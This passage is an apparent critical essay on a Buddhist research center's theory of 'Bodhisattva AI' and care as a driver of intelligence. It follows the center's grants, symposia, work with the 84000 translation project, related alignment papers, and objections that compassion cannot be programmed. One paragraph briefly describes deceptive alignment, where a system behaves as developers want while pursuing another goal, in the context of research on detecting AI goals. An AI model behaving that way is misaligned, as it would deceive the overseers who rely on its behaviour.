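The app receives the driver's destination but none of her fear, although the word "transfer" suggests that it receives both. Something like a transfer does happen between people. Sullberg points out that a person who picks up on someone else's stress experiences it as their own. If the airline cancels the flight, the app will keep directing the driver to the airport even though she no longer has any reason to go.

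### Partner or tool?

Witkowski and his co-authors conclude that people should see technology as a partner in a rich relationship rather than a tool that serves their needs. They recommend integration and mutual respect as the default. As in 2022, they also refuse to exclude an agent from moral concern because of its material or origin. They start from the premise that every intelligent agent needs to respond to a mismatch between what is and what should be, and take this as evidence that questions about what exists are intrinsically linked to ethics.

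But responding to a mismatch does not make a system worthy of respect. A guided missile constantly corrects its course toward its target, and nobody owes it any help. The "should" in such a system is a setting that somebody chose, and it gives other people no reason to want the same thing. The authors could reply that respect comes in degrees, and that the missile's claim to it is tiny and easily overridden. They would then have to explain why some agents have stronger claims than others, and having a loop cannot be the reason, because every agent has one.

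Perhaps an agent must also have something to lose. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025), which cites the center's 2022 paper for its idea of care, describes simulated agents that drift toward a terminal state representing death. Because their time is limited, these agents have a reason to do some things before others. The navigation app has nothing comparable to lose. But a programmer could add a terminal state to a simple program in an afternoon, and it is hard to believe that this alone would oblige anyone to keep the program running.

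Buddhists have traditionally based moral concern on sentience. They distinguish sentient beings from the "receptacle world", the environment those beings live in. Goodman warns that research on AI and plant learning may destabilize this distinction. The SCI loop doesn't depend on it, since a system can respond to a mismatch whether or not it feels anything. A conference report for Buddhistdoor Global classes large language models as insentient, but its author notes that some Mahāyāna texts attribute buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha, even to insentient beings. A Buddhist could therefore respect a machine without believing that it feels, but the reason would come from those texts, not from the loop.

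The paper's rejection of composition and history as criteria is better supported. If a machine turned out to suffer, its being made of silicon in a factory would not excuse ignoring it. This is a reason to keep an open mind about machines, but not to treat them as partners by default. A partnership based on mutual respect would also require the machine to respect its user, which a navigation app cannot do.

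### The third grant and its results

Four weeks after the paper appeared online, the center began work under another Templeton grant, which ran from July 28, 2023 to June 28, 2024. This was at least its third, after two totaling $333,496, and its amount is unclear. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation, the group aimed to help develop an AI agent with the characteristics of a Bodhisattva. It planned an initial gathering of AI researchers and Buddhist teachers, a period of intense collaboration, and a final meeting in the Himalayas that would lead to a collected volume or a special issue of a journal. It also planned to use storytelling to bring the ideas to the tech sector and the general public.

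The center's Bodhisattva AI does not seem to exist. In the last month of the grant, the Buddhistdoor Global feature still presented Bodhisattva-like AI as something people could "begin to envision", and its author called these reflections preliminary. John Dunne, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, similarly wrote in his abstract for the 2024 symposium at Rangjung Yeshe Institute that the center's model "enables us to imagine" a Bodhisattva AI.

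Researchers outside the center have since tried to write its idea of care as mathematics. Laukkonen and colleagues, in *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), build on the 2022 paper to define "Boundless Care" as the minimization of a quantity that can be written as an average:

$$F_{\text{care}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln q(s, w, u) - \ln p(o \mid s, w, \gamma_w) - \ln p(s, w \mid u) - \ln p(u)\big]$$

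Here *s* stands for the system's own states, *w* for the well-being of others, *u* for the courses of action open to the system and *o* for what it observes. The function *q* is the system's current estimate of the first three, and the *p* terms are its model of how these quantities are related. E<sub>q</sub> is the average over that estimate. The total falls as the estimate comes to agree with the model and the observations. γ<sub>w</sub> sets how much weight the system gives to evidence about others' well-being, and it rises when they are in distress.

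A system like this would pay close attention to suffering but wouldn't necessarily try to relieve it, because it could also lower the total by correctly predicting that everyone will be miserable. The formula has room for concern for others, but designers would have to supply that concern by giving the system a model in which others are expected to be well, so that their distress counts as an error to correct.

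The grant's other aims fared somewhat better. The 2024 symposium, where the center's members held a roundtable, may have been the planned Himalayan meeting, although the panelists' page does not connect it with the grant. *Insights* is the closest thing to a collected volume, but it began at the workshop, eight months before the grant started. The *BioSystems* paper came out too early to be a result of the grant. The public storytelling is easier to find. While the grant was still running, the illustrated Buddhistdoor Global feature explained the SCI loop to general readers.

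## A public program on Buddhism and AI, 2024 to 2026

Doctor wrote the Buddhistdoor Global feature to introduce a talk of the same name at a conference in Taipei in June 2024. Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Upcoming Conference to Explore "Buddhism, Consciousness, and AI"* (2024) also lists talks by Duane, on Buddhism and the corporation, and Witkowski, on harmonizing biological and technological minds. Over the next two years, Doctor presented the center's ideas in Hong Kong and Kathmandu. He also became an AI consultant to 84000, the nonprofit translating the Tibetan Buddhist canon into English.

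### The Hong Kong lecture

In *Buddhism and AI* (2024), the HKU Centre of Buddhist Studies announced a free public lecture by Doctor at the University of Hong Kong on the evening of November 7, 2024, in English with Mandarin interpretation. In the abstract, Doctor starts from a belief that he thinks Buddhism shares with the sciences of life and information, that no truly singular, permanent agents exist. Buddhism adds, he argues, that this insight goes together with compassionate care for all beings, and that such care fuels intelligence. Few biologists would object to the starting point, but their agreement doesn't support his claims about care.

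### The symposium in Kathmandu

Nine days later, the center sponsored a two-day symposium on "The Scholar-Practitioner in the Age of AI" at a hotel in Kathmandu. A scholar-practitioner both studies Buddhism academically and practices it, so many of the talks were about translation and teaching. Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *The 12th RYI International Symposium* (2024) lists the center as sponsor but gives no source for the money. The center's third Templeton grant had ended in June.

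The center held a roundtable called "The Study of Apparent Selves". Rangjung Yeshe Institute lists seven participants: Doctor, Duane, Solomonova, Witkowski, Levin and two people who did not work on the 2022 paper, Iman Gurung and Paul Colognese. Their abstract describes human beings as interconnected and "profoundly capable of care", and extends the center's ambitions to health, education, peacebuilding and care for the biosystem. Gurung's career fits this wider agenda. He trained in medicine and physiology, returned to Nepal after the 2015 earthquake to help coordinate rescue and relief for the government, and now advises politicians and invests in hydropower.

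Colognese gives the center a specialist in AI alignment, which it had lacked. He is an independent researcher with a doctorate in mathematics, and he is trying to develop a theory of agents and their goals that would help people detect and control the goals of AI systems. One of his concerns is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as its developers want while pursuing another goal. Research like this is necessary for applying the center's model to real AI systems, because the model's diagrams show what an agent cares about, and nobody can draw one for a real system without a way to find out what it is trying to achieve. Such a method might also distinguish an artificial Bodhisattva from an artificial Māra, whose concern extends just as far.

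The other speakers disagreed about how much a machine could have in common with a mind. Klaus-Dieter Mathes, a professor of Buddhist studies at the University of Hong Kong, was among the most skeptical of purely physical explanations. In his abstract he asks who or what does the measuring and calculating if there is no mind, and he argues that naturalistic accounts of life struggle to explain intention, free will and morality. He points to studies of experienced meditators in which mental training changed the brain and the biochemistry of the body's cells. These studies do not settle the matter, because materialists regard mental training as something the brain does and would expect such changes too.

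Jonardon Ganeri, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, was more welcoming to artificial minds. He discussed the Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa, who wrote in the voices of many invented authors he called heteronyms. Ganeri holds that Pessoa in effect regarded synthetic selves as true selves, and he finds the same idea in earlier Buddhist and other Indian writing. This is close to the center's notion of an apparent self. But Pessoa's heteronyms existed because a living poet imagined them, so they are an imperfect precedent for a program that runs without anyone imagining it.

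Nadav Amir, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, made the proposal closest to engineering. In standard reinforcement learning, designers decide in advance which features of a situation an agent should distinguish. Amir proposes that these distinctions should emerge from the agent's goals instead. For example, a hungry person sorts the objects in a room by whether they are edible, while a cold person sorts them by whether they give heat. Amir uses the term "telic state" for a group of experiences that are equivalent for a given goal. He bases the idea on *arthakriyā*, a concept from the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti. Like the center, he thinks that describing the world and evaluating it go together. His proposal is easier to test than the stress-care-intelligence loop because it is narrower. A researcher could build agents of both kinds, with preset or goal-based distinctions, and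 compare how well they learn.

Peter Hershock of the East-West Center in Honolulu worried more about people than about machines. He expected AI to affect Buddhist scholarship and practice more than the move from oral teaching to writing had. He saw constructive uses for it, but warned about the digital economy that competes for attention and the risk of handing over intelligent human practices to AI. The second warning raises a problem for the center's 2023 advice to integrate with technology by default, because people may become less able to do the practices that technology takes over.

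John Dunne addressed the center's theory most directly, in "Bodhisattva AI: Opportunities and Challenges". In his abstract he calls the model novel and the proposal bold. He says he will explore the theory's main features and raise "some key questions" about the challenges it faces, but he does not list the questions. RYI posted recordings of both days, but neither the institute nor the center seems to have published a written account of Dunne's criticisms or a reply to them.

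A written exchange would have been valuable because Dunne's work connects Buddhist philosophy with cognitive science, so he could examine both halves of the theory. He is also an academic adviser to RYI, so he approached the theory as a friend of the institution. Several of its hardest problems belong to his field, such as how a Bodhisattva who cares equally about everyone decides whom to help first.

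### Doctor's work for 84000

Doctor has translated for 84000 since the project began. 84000's *Dr. Thomas Doctor* describes him as new to the role of AI Strategic Consultant after 15 years of contributing. He held the post by November 2025. He is responsible for the organization's engagement with the AI community, and 84000 says he develops projects that bring insights from the Tibetan canon into discussions of AI alignment, safety and ethics. This is close to what the center set out to do in 2020, but 84000 is a far larger organization, with hundreds of scholars and a free online library.

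He also speaks publicly about AI as a tool for translators. Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future* (2025) quotes him as saying that machine translation tools "can and do help achieve the best possible quality" in the emerging translation. Such tools are appealing because the canon runs to about 230,000 pages. At the Kathmandu symposium, the RYI researcher Daniel McNamara had warned that they increasingly turn translators into editors. He argued that people who translate Buddhist teachings must remain especially attentive to their own meditation and to how those teachings pass from teacher to student.

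On July 26 and 27, 2025, 84000 brought AI researchers and Buddhist scholars together for a workshop in San Francisco. 84000's article *Bridging Buddhist Wisdom and AI Ethics* quotes and pictures Andreas Doctor, the organization's editorial director, but does not mention Thomas Doctor. The workshop falls within Thomas Doctor's remit as consultant, but that does not establish that he organized it, attended it, or was already a consultant at the time.

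The sessions covered Buddhist frameworks for reducing harm, bias and misalignment in AI, and ways to bring ideas about consciousness, interdependence and ethical intention into AI training. Participants also discussed how researchers and contemplative scholars could keep working together. An invitation from 84000, probably for the same event, describes an "intimate gathering" for people from the major language-model companies and leading Buddhist scholars. It is unclear which companies sent anyone.

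Max Song, an AI researcher and fellow of 84000, suggested that its translations are a unique body of data that could help guide superintelligence toward the well-being of all life. By then 84000 had published 385 texts. Since anyone can read them online, AI developers may well have trained models on many of them already. That training can teach a model to explain compassion without making it act compassionately. Developers would have to use the texts more deliberately, for instance by turning passages into principles and training a model to judge its own answers against them.

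The planned results were working groups and a lasting partnership with alignment researchers. 84000 has publicly described the follow-up only in general terms, and no joint project or training method seems to have resulted so far. The organization has continued to discuss AI, but more in relation to its own work. 84000's *AI, Authenticity, and the Transmission of Buddhism* (2026) announced an online talk on May 23, 2026 by Andreas Doctor and the scholar Heidi Koppl on whether AI can convey the living understanding needed to transmit the teachings.

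### How far the center's ideas have traveled

The people around the center are closely connected. Adam Goldstein, for example, a co-founder of the company Softmax who took part in the San Francisco workshop, had already spoken at the Kathmandu symposium about what exactly is artificial in AI. He had also been a visiting scientist in Levin's laboratory and had co-founded Astonishing Labs, which sponsors research there, according to the declaration of interests in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026). Such connections help ideas circulate, but they make it harder to tell whether people outside the circle find the ideas useful.

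The clearest case of outside use of the center's work is *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025), by Ruben Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, none of whom belongs to the center. They propose building four principles into AI: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality (loosening the boundary between self and other) and boundless care. They cite two sources for boundless care, the eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva and the center's 2022 paper. They cite the center's paper again for the idea that a wise model of the world could make a system act well without a list of rules.

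Laukkonen and his co-authors also ran a test, which the center had not done. When they prompted OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to reflect on the principles, its score improved on AILuminate, a benchmark for the safety of a model's answers. The score improved most when they combined principles. This result modestly supports putting Buddhist ideas into prompts, but it is not evidence that care drives intelligence, because the benchmark does not measure how well a model solves problems. A model can also follow an instruction to reflect on care without any commitment of its own.

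Levin has continued to use the idea of care in his later work. Pezzulo and Levin write of a feedback between intelligence and an agent's "radius of care", and describe the light cone as the size of the things an agent "functionally cares about". But they now treat the cone as having many dimensions, including the distance an agent can reach, the variety of means it has and the range of others it cares for, and they say that these need not grow together. A honey bee, for example, can navigate over a wide area but plans only a short time ahead. This change makes the theory more believable, but it weakens the 2022 claim that a vow of universal care would by itself expand intelligence.

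Levin also co-wrote *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) with fifteen others, including contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Positive Alignment* argues that developers should build AI that actively supports human and ecological flourishing as well as avoiding harm. This aim resembles the center's, but the paper introduces it through positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, and leaves users and communities to decide for themselves what flourishing means. Doctor's Bodhisattva-like AI would start from a single ideal that he considers universal. The paper connects a member of the center with researchers at the leading laboratories, but it is weak evidence that those researchers have adopted the center's model.

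Neither of these 2026 papers lists the center among Levin's affiliations, and the center does not seem to have announced a new grant, a third model or another symposium that year. Doctor's own interests may have moved toward education. Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Town Hall & Discussion with Principal Prof. Dr. Thomas Doctor* reports a talk he gave to students on February 4 of an unstated year, 2024 or later, about whether AI can contribute to training in debate and critical reasoning. Debate is central to Tibetan monastic education, where one student defends a thesis and another tries to force a contradiction. This question is narrower than how to build a Bodhisattva, and a school could answer it within a year by having some students practice against a chatbot and comparing them with the rest.

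### Can anyone program compassion?

By the end of 2026, the idea of a Buddhist AI had drawn a broad objection from within Buddhism. M. J. Crockett, a Princeton psychologist and student of the Zen teacher Joan Halifax, published the essay *What AI Can't Know* in the magazine Lion's Roar on December 2, 2026. Crockett argues that nobody can program compassion, because ethical wisdom depends on bodies and relationships and passes from person to person, "warm hand to warm hand". The essay's target is much wider than the center, and includes meditation apps, digital copies of living teachers, and AI companies that look to Buddhism for help making their systems good.

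Crockett grants that an AI teacher would have its attractions. It could quote any sutra at any hour and would have none of the bodily temptations that make it hard for people to be good. Crockett contrasts this with an afternoon spent lying in the grass with Halifax a few days before the teacher's heart surgery. Crockett was distracted, and worried for weeks about having wasted what might have been their last time together. A chatbot could repeat everything Halifax said that day, but it has no life to lose and could not have lain there with her student.

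Crockett made a more scientific argument in a November lecture. Ross (2026) reports in *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* that Crockett described much research on the human mind as "DEAD", meaning decontextualized, engineered, anonymized and disembodied. In one such experiment, participants at a computer receive $10 and decide whether to share it with a stranger they will never meet. Crockett considers this a "narrow sliver" of human generosity, so an AI model that reproduces people's choices in the experiment has matched only that sliver.

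The criticism also applies to the center's definition of stress, which leaves out context and the body. Crockett's argument is limited, though, because if tests leave out most of human generosity, their results cannot establish whether machines have it or lack it.

The center's definition of care does not require a body. The center could also accept much of what Crockett says about relationships. In its 2023 paper, a person and a machine can form a single loop, and a Bodhisattva develops compassion through long practice after taking the vow. On this view, engineers would build a system that could learn compassion in the company of people, rather than write it into a program as a set of rules.

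Whether this answers the objection depends on what compassion is. If it means noticing suffering and reliably relieving it, Crockett would have to explain why only a creature with a body could do that. A stranger's letter can comfort someone in grief without physical contact, though a person with a body wrote it. If compassion means being moved by another's pain, the center's answer doesn't address the objection, because a system can meet the center's definition of care and feel nothing.

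Buddhist history supports both sides. In a paper on AI, 84000 notes that for the first few centuries Buddhists preserved the teachings by reciting them to one another, much as Crockett would expect. But at the Kathmandu symposium James Gentry, a scholar of Tibetan Buddhism at Stanford, spoke about statues, amulets, pills and books that Tibetans designed to heal or liberate people who see, wear or taste them. He compared these "smart" and "kind" objects with AI devices. Tibetans understood the objects as extensions of an awakened being's concern for others. By analogy, a machine could extend its makers' compassion to others, which is a more modest hope than a machine that has taken the vow itself.

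Crockett also objects to what enthusiasm for such machines implies about people. *Compassion at the Frontier*, an account of a panel discussion, quotes Crockett as saying that "techno-optimism is actually human pessimism". Crockett's example there is the claim that chatbots can replace therapists, which treats compassion as hard work that people would rather avoid. The center has at times invited this charge. It asks whether humans or AI are more trustworthy, according to an undated Rangjung Yeshe Institute notice, *The Center for the Study of Apparent Selves (CSAS)*, and Doctor's feature calls humanity's record of caring inconsistent. But Buddhistdoor Global also printed Doctor's view that people must greatly increase their own empathy and responsibility if AI is to fulfill its promise.

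The center's own model is another reason to take Crockett's worry seriously. People who left the hard work of compassion to machines would avoid the kind of stress that, in Doctor's account, makes a mind grow.
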